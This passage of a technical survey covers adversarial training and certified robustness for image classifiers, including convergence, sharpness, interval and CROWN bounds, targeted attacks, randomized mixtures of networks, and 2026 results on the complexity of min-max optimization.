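The second term does not shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other, because the worst perturbation can jump when two perturbations tie. The term grows with ε, and Liu and colleagues call the resulting gradients *scattered*. They also prove a weaker SGD guarantee under this bound, assuming unbiased gradients of φ. With a small enough constant step size and a long enough run, the probability of a gradient longer than 10εK is below 5%, but shorter gradients may persist indefinitely.

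Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 compared ε = 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. During the first 2,000 updates, gradients were smaller for larger ε, the weights moved less, and the error on attacked training images fell more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, gradients had almost vanished in ordinary training (ε = 0) but were larger for larger ε, which suggests that the weights were still bouncing around.

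The slow start may be related to ReLU units that switch off. Liu and colleagues point out that adversarial training favours units whose output is always zero, since no perturbation can affect them. If every unit in a layer is off for every picture, the network's answer is constant and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. Small networks are most at risk, which could explain why some gave every picture the same label.

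Liu and colleagues also looked for the jumps directly. They moved the trained weights a small distance in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two ends. The perturbations were very similar when the direction was random, but much less so when it was the direction in which the loss curved most. This is some evidence that near-ties between perturbations affect training in practice, although they compared the perturbations rather than their weight gradients.

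Raising ε gradually from zero to its target eases the slow start. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, this made training work over a wider range of learning rates and raised accuracy under Square Attack from 80.4% to 83.2%. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not have a similar benefit. On CIFAR10, raising ε gradually improved ResNet-18's accuracy from 42.7% to 44.3% under a 100-step version of PGD with an adaptive step size. Combining the predictions of three networks saved during one run helped more, giving 49.7% with a constant ε and 50.3% with a gradually raised one.

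### Sharpness during training

The *sharpness* of a loss is its largest curvature in any direction of weight space, which is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. It determines which step sizes are stable. For the loss ½λθ², which has sharpness λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so θ overshoots the minimum and ends up further away than it started.

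In ordinary training with the full data set at each step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a pattern known as the *edge of stability*. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, tested whether this also happens in adversarial training. Their theorems concern logistic regression, but their experiments trained four kinds of neural network on CIFAR10: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. In ordinary training, sharpness rose and then oscillated around 2/η, except in the fully connected network at one small step size. In adversarial training, it also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below 2/η. This happened with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

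When Feng and Paudice trained the convolutional network with small random perturbations instead of attacks, sharpness behaved much as it does in ordinary training. So changing the training pictures, and therefore the loss, at every step is not enough to cause the decline seen with attacks.

Feng and Paudice also found the decline in a model with two weights, x and y, where the attacker adds δ between −c and c to x. The loss is a function of (x + δ)y that is quadratic near zero and linear further out. Without an attacker, the loss is zero whenever x or y is zero. From the starting points they consider, gradient descent with a small η ends at x = 0 with y still large, and the sharpness there is within a constant of 2/η. With an attacker, this point is no longer a minimum, because any nonzero δ makes the product nonzero. The only minima have y = 0, where the sharpness is (|x| + c)². Under a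 mild technical condition, they prove that training ends with x at most of order √η, so the final sharpness is at most of order η + c². For η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, this bound is 0.02 up to a constant factor, while 2/η is 200.

These results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that the loss around the final weights was *sharper* for larger ε. The choice of loss is one likely reason. Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy, whose curvature shrinks towards zero as a network becomes confident and correct on its training pictures. Ordinary training reaches that state much more easily than adversarial training does. Feng and Paudice used squared error, which does not flatten this way. They also used full-batch gradient descent instead of SGD.

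Low sharpness also does not make φ smooth. In their network experiments, Feng and Paudice computed the second derivatives with the perturbations held fixed, as most such studies do. This omits how the gradient changes when the worst perturbation moves or jumps, and that change is the source of the extra term in Liu and colleagues' bound.

### Robustness on new pictures

A falling robust loss on the training set does not ensure robustness on new pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that an earlier checkpoint of PGD training can be far more robust on test pictures than the final one. In this *robust overfitting*, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the attack keeps working. The optimiser keeps lowering the robust loss on the training pictures, but the later improvements do not carry over to other pictures. By stopping early, Rice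 and colleagues reached 56.8% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR10, which matched the best methods of the time. They argue that early stopping could have produced virtually all the recent gains over plain PGD training.

The gap between training and test accuracy remains large. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, PGD training with averaged weights achieved the highest CIFAR10 accuracy under AutoAttack, 50.5% at ε = 8/255. The same networks classified 82.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. Without weight averaging, PGD training reached 44.3% under attack. These figures are for ResNet-18 without additional data. Pan and Yao note that the leading entries on RobustBench, the most widely used public leaderboard, use various other architectures and increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated training pictures, so it is hard to tell how much of their robustness comes from the training method.

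## Can the inner problem be replaced by an easier one?

Lowering the loss that an attack finds does not always lower the robust loss φ, so *certified training* minimises an upper bound on φ instead. If the upper bound is small, so is φ. Some other methods keep the attack but change what it maximises, and others choose at random between several networks.

### Minimising an upper bound

The simplest upper bound comes from *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which computes lower and upper bounds on the value of every unit. If the inputs to an affine layer Wx + b lie in intervals with centres c and half-widths r, the outputs lie in intervals with centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU layer, IBP applies ReLU to both ends of each interval.

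Take a picture with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and let ε = 0.1. The pixels can then range over [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5]. Suppose that the network has two hidden units, with outputs a₁ and a₂ after ReLU:

| Quantity | Formula | Interval | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 | [−0.1, 0.3] | [0, 0.3] |
| Second unit | x₁ + x₂ − 0.7 | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| Lead of the correct logit | a₂ − a₁ + 0.1 | [−0.1, 0.6] | – |

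The lower end of the last interval is negative, so IBP cannot rule out a wrong answer, although the lead never actually falls below 0.1. The bound is loose because IBP combined a₁ = 0.3, which needs x₁ = 0.7, with a₂ = 0.1, which needs x₁ = 0.5. With two classes the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−lead)), so IBP's upper bound is 0.744, while the true value of φ is 0.644.

Training can minimise this bound without running an attack, because the bound is an explicit function of the weights that backpropagation can differentiate. The bound has kinks but is tame, so the theorem of Davis and colleagues applies to it under the same assumptions as in ordinary training. But the limit points are stationary points of the bound, which need not be stationary points of φ.

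### Why tighter bounds can train worse

CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, is a tighter method because it takes into account that both hidden units depend on the same pixels. It bounds each unit between linear functions of the previous layer and substitutes backwards until only pixels remain. In the example, it bounds a₁ from above by the line 0.75(x₁ − x₂). The lead is then at least 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.6, which is never below 0.05, so CROWN proves that the answer is safe.

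In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with such bounds produced less robust networks. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five methods and measured *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures for which a method proves that no allowed perturbation changes the correct answer. The tightness score measures how well each method certifies an ordinarily trained network over a range of ε.

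| Method | Tightness | Continuous loss? | Sensitivity to weights | Certified accuracy, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% |

On three other image datasets, no tighter method consistently beat IBP, although CROWN-IBP (R) did slightly better in one case. Jovanović and colleagues also prove that a strictly tighter method could never do worse with a perfect optimiser, so the cause must lie in the optimisation. They attribute this to jumps in the loss and high sensitivity to the weights.

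Their example of a jump uses a network with one weight, w, that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. When a ReLU may be either on or off, CROWN bounds its output from below by zero or by the ReLU's own input, depending on which end of that input's range is farther from zero. For w between −1 and 0, it chooses zero, and the lower bound on the network's output is 1. For w just above 0, it chooses the input, and the lower bound is w. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, and the slope on either side does not indicate the drop. The convergence theorem for tame functions does not cover a loss with such jumps.

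To measure sensitivity, Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights a distance t along the gradient and examined how the bounds depend on t. IBP bounds are piecewise linear in t, while CROWN and DeepZ bounds are ratios of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case for a network with three affine layers of 100 units. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

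Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of jumps more directly. They made IBP looser by widening every interval by 1 at each end before each ReLU, and certified accuracy fell to 80.0%. They then widened the intervals by a varying amount between 0 and 1, which gave tighter bounds but added jumps. Accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with very many. Changes to existing methods that improved continuity or sensitivity often made the bounds looser, and none of the modified methods beat IBP.

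### Smoothing the loss

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) keeps the tight bounds and smooths the loss instead. It replaces the loss at each choice of weights with the average loss over Gaussian perturbations of those weights. If the original loss does not grow too fast, this average has derivatives of every order, even where the original is discontinuous.

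Suppose training minimises the one-weight bound above, starting at w = 0.5. The slope is 1, so w moves down towards zero. The step that crosses zero raises the bound to 1, where the slope is zero, so training stops. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the smoothed bound has slope −3.5 at w = 0, so descent increases w, which can settle near 0.17.

Computing the average exactly is infeasible for a network, so Balauca and colleagues tried two estimates. PGPE compares the losses at many pairs of opposite weight perturbations, while RGS averages the gradients at a few perturbed weights. In the example, RGS would on average give a slope of +0.5 at w = 0, because half of the samples have slope 1, half have slope 0 and none lands on the jump. Because PGPE compares losses, it can detect jumps that RGS misses, but it needs far more computation.

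With PGPE, CROWN overtook IBP on a small convolutional network:

| Data and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

These certified accuracies support the view that the loss surface, and not tightness itself, limited CROWN's performance. But plain IBP remained the best choice at the larger values of ε. RGS runs up to 40 times faster than PGPE. On a five-layer network, it also raised CROWN's certified accuracy on CIFAR10 from 53.2% to 54.9% at ε = 2/255. Balauca and colleagues could not apply it to the larger networks that hold the current records, because CROWN's bounds require too much computation there.

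### Combining bounds with attacks

The best-performing methods for ReLU networks now mix the IBP bound with the loss that an attack finds. If U is the upper bound and τ the attack's shortfall, a simple version minimises

sU + (1 − s)(φ − τ), with s between 0 and 1.

This is still an upper bound on φ if s(U − φ) ≥ (1 − s)τ, but nobody can check that condition during training because φ and τ are unknown. The attack also reintroduces the inexact gradients that IBP removes. A separate verifier provides the guarantee after training.

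A verifier can certify few of the predictions of a network trained only against attacks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested a PGD-trained network on CIFAR10 with ε = 2/255. It kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier, with up to ten minutes per picture, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test pictures. For a network trained with a mixed loss, the figures were 70.7% and 64.4%. The PGD-trained network's low certified accuracy shows that the verifier could not settle the question in time, not that the network is fragile.

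De Palma's mixed method uses *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another, to transfer some of the PGD-trained network's accuracy. AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also uses distillation. On attacked pictures it trains the network to reproduce the answers that a PGD-trained network gives on the unaltered ones, and it adds the IBP bound to the loss. It reached the highest certified accuracies among the ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues compared on CIFAR10:

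| Method | Unaltered, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Unaltered, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP, a mixed loss | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet, not a ReLU network | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At ε = 8/255, the AD-CERT network had 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 35.8% and 36.7%. We can't bound the robust accuracy of a PGD-trained network nearly as tightly. However, the PGD-trained network that it was trained to imitate, which has the same architecture, was more accurate both on unaltered pictures (73.6%, almost 20 points higher) and under AutoAttack (42.0%).

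Progress at this larger ε has been slow. AD-CERT is only about half a point ahead of plain IBP, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited here. SortNet does better by using an architecture whose output can change no faster than its input.

Comparisons between methods also depend on tuning. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gave each method the same tuning budget and compared the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Many earlier methods improved markedly, which made recent advances look smaller, especially for large ε. No method was best everywhere. MTL-IBP tended to give stronger guarantees, while SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an attack's result, did better when ordinary accuracy mattered more.

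### Giving the attacker a different objective

Certified training replaces the maximum with a bound but keeps cross-entropy as the loss. In the paper that shares its title with Cevher's seminar slides, Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues argue that an attacker should not maximise cross-entropy. The attacker wants a wrong answer, and cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor. Minimising this bound in training forces the error down, but an attacker who maximises it may not cause a wrong answer.

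With ten classes, a network can classify an input correctly with a cross-entropy loss close to log 10 ≈ 2.30, if it spreads its probability almost evenly. It can also misclassify an input with a loss barely above log 2 ≈ 0.69, if the correct class comes a close second. An attacker who compares losses would prefer the first case.

Robey and colleagues give an example in which even the exact maximiser fails. A linear classifier maps (x₁, x₂) to the logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input (0, −1) by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.8.

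| Attack | Perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | Correct |
| Maximise cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | Correct |
| Maximise a margin | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | Wrong |

The first attack uses its entire perturbation to lower the correct logit, which reduces its lead over both wrong logits equally. The second lowers the correct logit less but raises one wrong logit above it. This problem does not arise with only two classes, because cross-entropy then depends only on the margin.

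For each wrong class j, their algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), searches for the perturbation that maximises the margin f_j − f_y, where f_j is the logit of class j and f_y that of the correct class. It keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. If all these maximisations are exact, a positive largest margin means the attack has found an error, and a negative one proves that no allowed perturbation causes an error. The weight update still lowers cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation, so the attacker and the trainer now have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

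The inner problem becomes easier within a single activation region, where the margin is affine in δ and one sign step finds its maximum over an ℓ∞ ball. Across regions, the margin still has local maxima, and the NP-hardness proof for ReLU networks holds even for a single output.

There is also a loss on the convergence side. Danskin's theorem no longer applies, because the perturbation does not maximise the loss that the trainer lowers. If two perturbations tie for the largest margin but have different cross-entropies, a tiny change in the weights can switch between them and make the trainer's objective jump. The robust loss φ has kinks at ties but no jumps. (For two classes, Mianjy and Arora have a convergence guarantee with a related "reflected" loss.)

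In experiments, Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with ε = 8/255. APGD, below, is AutoAttack's version of PGD. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint and then of the last:

| Training attack | Unaltered | 40-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7%, 83.2% | 45.9%, 39.5% | 44.4%, 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4%, 85.3% | 45.2%, 45.0% | 44.3%, 44.1% |
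| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1%, 81.7% | 49.2%, 48.7% | 45.3%, 45.3% |

With ten steps and early stopping, BETA was no more robust than PGD. Its advantage was that its robustness hardly declined by the end of training. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong objective for the attacker. However, the size of the effect is uncertain because the PGD-trained network lost more than six points under one attack and less than two under the other.

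Training with BETA takes much more computation than training with PGD. With ten classes, BETA runs nine attacks on each image, so at ten steps per attack each update takes 91 gradient computations, compared with 11 for PGD. The number of attacks grows with the number of classes.

BETA compares more favourably when used for evaluation. On nine leading robust networks, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. But a targeted attack included in AutoAttack did equally well or slightly better with the same number of steps, so good evaluations had already largely avoided the problem with cross-entropy.

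### Choosing a network at random

A defender can also train several networks and choose one at random for each picture. The attacker knows the probabilities but has to pick a perturbation before learning which network will answer. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) illustrates the benefit with points on a line. Half of the data lies at 0 and belongs to the negative class. The other half is split equally between −1 and +1 and belongs to the positive class. The attacker can move each point by up to 1.

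One classifier answers "positive" to the left of −½, and another does so to the right of +½. Used alone, either can be made wrong on every point. Suppose instead that the defender uses the first with probability λ. The attacker can move a point from 0 to −1, which fools the first classifier, or to +1, which fools the second, but not both. Moving the positive points to 0 fools both classifiers. The error rate is therefore

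½ + ½ max(λ, 1 − λ),

which falls from 1 to ¾ at λ = ½. The minimum is at a kink where two attacks tie, but the function is convex, so there are no poor local minima to get stuck in.

This holds for any fixed set of networks. Let λₖ be the probability of using network k and gₖ(δ) its loss. The robust loss for one picture is

φ(λ) = max over δ in S of Σₖ λₖgₖ(δ).

For each δ the sum is linear in λ, so its maximum over δ is convex in λ. Meunier and colleagues also prove that, for any bounded loss that satisfies a mild continuity condition, the order of play does not affect the game's value if both players may randomise. An approximate equilibrium then always exists, even when the deterministic game has none.

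Their algorithm attacks the current mixture, records each network's loss on the attacked data, and moves λ against this vector of losses, projecting the result back onto the set of probabilities. Suppose that there are L networks, losses lie between 0 and M, and the attack gets each network's average loss right to within ρ of its value under an exact attack. After T steps, the best mixture found satisfies

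φ(λ) − φ* ≤ 2ρ + 2M√L/√T,

where φ* is the lowest robust loss of any mixture. For two networks and M = 1, making the second term 0.01 takes 80,000 steps.

Convexity makes an imperfect attack much less dangerous here. Let v be the vector of network losses at a perturbation that falls short of the maximum by τ. Then v·λ is at least φ(λ) − τ. For the best mixture λ*, v·λ* is at most φ(λ*), since no perturbation can exceed the maximum. Subtracting gives

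φ(λ) − φ(λ*) ≤ v·(λ − λ*) + τ.

The usual proof for subgradient methods bounds the first term on the right, so the attack's shortfall adds at most τ to the final error. This limit does not apply to ordinary adversarial training, because φ is not convex in a network's weights.

The attack itself remains NP-hard in general, because setting one probability to 1 recovers the original inner problem.

Meunier and colleagues also propose a version without an attack, which replaces the maximum with a smooth average of the loss over m random perturbations, weighted towards larger losses. The resulting objective is smooth and convex in λ, and an accelerated gradient method converges at a rate of 1/T² after T steps. But the bound on the sampling error is of order M·exp(M/κ)·√(log L/m), where a smaller κ brings the average closer to the true maximum. For M = 1 and κ = 0.1, the exponential factor is about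 22,000, so the bound is useful only with hundreds of millions of samples or more for each picture.

The problem is also convex only in the probabilities, with the networks fixed. In their CIFAR10 experiments, Meunier and colleagues had to train the networks too, so they alternated between updating the probabilities λ and training a randomly chosen ResNet-18 against PGD attacks on the mixture. The mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, and no less accurate on unaltered pictures. Each figure came from the better of two runs. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

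## Is finding a saddle point tractable in general?

Choosing at random between fixed networks gives a problem that is convex in the probabilities. But with a single network, the loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation, and the game may have no saddle point. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proved that even deciding whether an approximate saddle point exists is NP-hard for smooth losses. Researchers have therefore studied local versions of the problem. The weakest always has a solution, but results from 2026 show that no method that uses only loss values and gradients can find one efficiently for every smooth loss.

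### Three local targets

At a *local Nash equilibrium* (θ*,δ*), neither player can gain by a small move while the other stays put. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, objected that this ignores the order of play, since in adversarial training the attacker chooses a perturbation after seeing the weights. They proposed the *local minimax point*, where the attacker may respond to a change in the weights by moving a short distance from δ*. The perturbation δ* must be a local maximum of the loss at θ*, and θ* must be a local minimum of the loss after the attacker's response, however short the distance allowed. The third target is a stationary point of φ, where the attacker may respond with any allowed perturbation, however far from δ*.

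Jin and colleagues separate local Nash equilibria from local minimax points with the loss g(θ,δ) = −θ² + 5θδ − δ². If δ stays at 0, the loss is −θ², which the trainer can lower by moving θ away from 0 in either direction, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the attacker's best reply to θ is δ = 5θ/2, which makes the loss 21θ²/4. Any move away from θ = 0 then raises the loss, so the origin is a local minimax point. Every local Nash equilibrium, however, is a local minimax point.

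Neither has to be near a minimum of φ. Another of their examples is g(θ,δ) = 0.2θδ − cos δ, with θ between −1 and 1 and δ between −4 and 4. As a function of δ, the loss has one peak near −π and another near π. The two peaks are equally high at θ = 0, and φ is about 1 + 0.63|θ|.

| Point | What it is | Loss there | Robust loss φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0, δ = π or −π | Minimum of φ | 1 | 1 |
| θ = 0, δ = 0 | Both gradients are zero | −1 | 1 |
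| θ = 1, δ ≈ −2.94 | Local Nash equilibrium | 0.39 | 1.65 |

At the minimum of φ, the weight gradient is 0.63 at one peak and −0.63 at the other. Neither is zero, so neither pair is a local Nash equilibrium or a local minimax point. At the origin, both gradients vanish because the attacker is at the *lowest* loss. At the local Nash equilibrium, the trainer has pushed θ to its limit to lower the left peak, which has raised the right one. φ is at its maximum there, so a method that found this equilibrium would return the least robust weights available.

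### Why simultaneous steps can spiral

The simplest method for a two-player game is *gradient descent-ascent*, in which θ takes a step down its gradient while δ takes a step up. For g = θδ, whose only saddle point is the origin, the steps are

θ′ = θ − ηδ and δ′ = δ + ηθ.

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

θ′² + δ′² = (1 + η²)(θ² + δ²).

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²), and the two players spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. After 1,000 steps, the distance is about 145 times what it was at the start. A smaller η slows the spiral but cannot reverse it. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) note in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* that unequal constant step sizes do not help either. Clipping δ to [−1,1] stops the growth, but the players keep circling, and θ swings between about −1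 and 1.

Adversarial training does not behave this way on the same loss, because it restarts the attack for every batch and runs it towards the maximum before each weight update. With δ between −1 and 1, the robust loss is |θ|, so each update moves the weight towards zero by η until it is within η of zero, where it stays.

An intermediate method lets both players step together but makes the attacker's step r times as large as the trainer's. For −θ² + 5θδ − δ² and very small steps, this converges to the origin if r is greater than 1 and moves away from it if r is less than 1. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as r grows without limit, the points that attract the method are the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases where the loss has no curvature along some direction of δ. The loss θδ is one of these cases, so the method spirals on it whatever the ratio of step sizes.

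Ordinary minimisation cannot cycle like this. Daskalakis and colleagues explain that if both players were lowering the same loss, every improving move would reduce it, so they could never return to an earlier point. They could also tell from the loss how far along the path they were. When one player lowers the loss and the other raises it, the loss goes up and down, and the players can return to an earlier point.

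### PPAD

The hardness theorems concern finding a pair (θ,δ) that is *stationary for both players*, which is a weaker target than a local Nash equilibrium or a local minimax point. At such a pair, to first order, neither player can gain more than ν from any move within its own set. For the attacker, this is the first-order stationary condition of Wang and colleagues, c(δ) ≤ ν, and the trainer must satisfy the corresponding condition for the weights. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, point out that the standard local solutions all satisfy this condition, which makes a hardness result for stationary pairs stronger than one for those solutions.

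If θ and δ each range over a box and g is smooth, such a pair always exists. One step of gradient descent-ascent, followed by projection, is a continuous map from the combined box to itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this map has a fixed point, and any fixed point is stationary for both players.

NP-hardness is the wrong measure of difficulty here because a solution always exists. Complexity theorists instead use the class *PPAD*, which they define through the following problem. A network has 2ⁿ nodes joined by arrows, and each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. A short program gives the neighbours of any node, but there are far too many nodes to list. Given the start of one line, the task is to find any other endpoint of a line.

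Another end must exist, because every line that starts must also stop. Following the arrows will reach it but may take about 2ⁿ steps, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. PPAD contains every search problem that translates efficiently into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-hard if the puzzle translates efficiently into it, so a fast method for one PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Finding Brouwer fixed points and finding Nash equilibria of two-player games are PPAD-hard.

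### How a proof works

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a stationary pair is PPAD-hard when a joint constraint links the players' choices, so that the allowed δ depends on θ. In adversarial training the constraints are separate, because the attacker's perturbation set does not depend on the weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler proof that makes the role of the joint constraint easy to see.

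The proof starts from a problem called a variational inequality. Given a map F that assigns an arrow to every point of a cube, find a point z such that

F(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0 for every z′ in the cube.

At a solution, a particle moving along −F is at rest, either because F(z) is zero or because the walls of the cube stop it. Minimising a function finds such a point when F is the gradient of that function. But F can also circulate, which a gradient cannot do, as F(z) = (z₂ − ½, ½ − z₁) does around the centre of a square. Finding a solution is PPAD-hard even for maps of the form F(z) = Dz + c.

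Now let the two players choose points θ and δ in the cube, require every coordinate of θ to stay close to the same coordinate of δ, and set

g(θ,δ) = (θ − δ)·F(θ).

The gradient with respect to δ is −F(θ). The gradient with respect to θ is F(θ) plus a term proportional to θ − δ, which the joint constraint keeps small. Since the trainer descends and the attacker ascends, both move roughly along −F(θ). If the joint constraint stops one player from getting further ahead, the other can still catch up. At a stationary pair, θ must therefore approximately solve the variational inequality, so a fast method for finding such pairs would also solve a PPAD-hard problem quickly.

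This proof fails without the joint constraint. The loss is linear in δ, so it is concave in δ, and known methods can find a local solution for such losses under separate constraints with polynomially many queries.

In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni's *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* got round this by adding a second PPAD-hard problem, that of finding consistent values for the wires of a logic circuit that contains loops. Each wire has its own block of θ and its own block of δ, and carries the value 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close. Wherever the circuit requires a 1, the loss activates a copy of the variational inequality. At a stationary pair, either the blocks for such a wire are far apart and the wire carries the right value, or they are close and one of them solves the variational inequality. In both cases, finding the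 stationary pair solves a PPAD-hard problem.

Most of the technical work goes into controlling the interference that arises because a wire also feeds later gates, which add an unwanted term to the gradients of the wire's own block. Bernasconi and Castiglioni make n copies of each block and add Mᵢ‖θᵢ − δᵢ‖² to the loss for copy i, with the weights Mᵢ evenly spaced from negative to positive. The unwanted term acts like an extra weight whose size grows like log n, while the range of the Mᵢ grows like n. For large n, Mᵢ therefore nearly cancels the unwanted term in some of the copies.

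### The results of 2026

The February theorem rules out fast methods only if PPAD contains problems with no fast solution. In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues removed that assumption by counting queries instead of computing time. They hid part of the circuit inside a function that the method can access only by querying its values. The number of queries must then grow exponentially, even with unlimited computation between them.

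These losses encode elaborate circuits, but simpler losses can also be hard. In June, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed this for quadratic polynomials without squared terms, in which each variable appears in at most three terms. In October, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) considered the smallest possible game, in which each player chooses one number.

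In the table, d is the number of variables each player controls, except in the first two rows, where it is the total. "Inverse polynomial" means that ν shrinks like a fixed power of 1/d.

| Result | Domain | Accuracy ν | Access to the loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2020 | Polytope in [0,1]ᵈ, joint constraints | Inverse polynomial | A program for g and its gradient | PPAD-hard |
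| Daskalakis and colleagues, 2020 | The same | Inverse polynomial | Queries to g and its gradient | Exponential in d |
| Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026 | [0,1]ᵈ for each player | Inverse polynomial | Circuits for g and its gradient | PPAD-hard |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, May 2026 | [0,1]ᵈ for each player | Inverse polynomial | Queries to g and its derivatives up to any fixed order | Exponential in a power of d |
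| Bernasconi and colleagues, June 2026 | [0,1]ᵈ for each player | Inverse polynomial | The coefficients of a quadratic polynomial | PPAD-hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, October 2026 | [0,1] for each player | Can be exponentially small | A program for g and its gradient | CLS-hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, October 2026 | [0,1] for each player | Any small ν | Queries to g and its gradient, without randomness | At least of order 1/√ν |

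For comparison, projected gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point of a smooth function on a cube using O(1/ν²) gradient queries, regardless of the cube's dimension.

The two-dimensional result is weaker than the others. CLS is the part of PPAD whose problems also have a measure of progress, like the loss in ordinary minimisation. With only two variables, a method can check every point of a fine grid in about 1/ν² evaluations. The CLS result therefore rules out only methods whose running time grows like a power of the number of *digits* of accuracy, assuming that CLS contains hard problems. The PPAD-hardness proofs need many dimensions, and Bernasconi and Castiglioni left the case of a fixed dimension open. It also remains open whether a fixed accuracy, such as ν = 0.01, is hard to reach under separate constraints as d grows.

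### What follows for adversarial training

The theorems rule out a guarantee that a gradient method quickly finds a stationary pair for every smooth loss with separate constraints. Any such guarantee for adversarial training therefore has to use some property of the network, the data or the attack. Concavity in δ would be enough, but the loss of a trained network is not concave in δ, and using second derivatives would not help.

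The theorems concern the worst case, and the hard losses encode logic puzzles, so they do not show that adversarial training is hard for the networks people use. The query bound is also weak at practical sizes. In the May proof, a circuit with m wires requires at least about 2 to the power m^(1/3) queries, but the loss that encodes it has d variables, where d is about m¹². The exponent therefore grows only like d^(1/36), up to a constant factor. For a billion variables, d^(1/36) is less than 2.

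Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that hardness is a fundamental reason why generative adversarial networks and adversarially robust networks are difficult to train. However, the connection to PGD training is loose, because PGD training seeks weights that minimise φ. In the cosine example, those weights do not form a stationary pair with any perturbation that attains the maximum there. PGD training also does not circle as descent-ascent does on θδ, and in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on perturbed pictures fell steadily.

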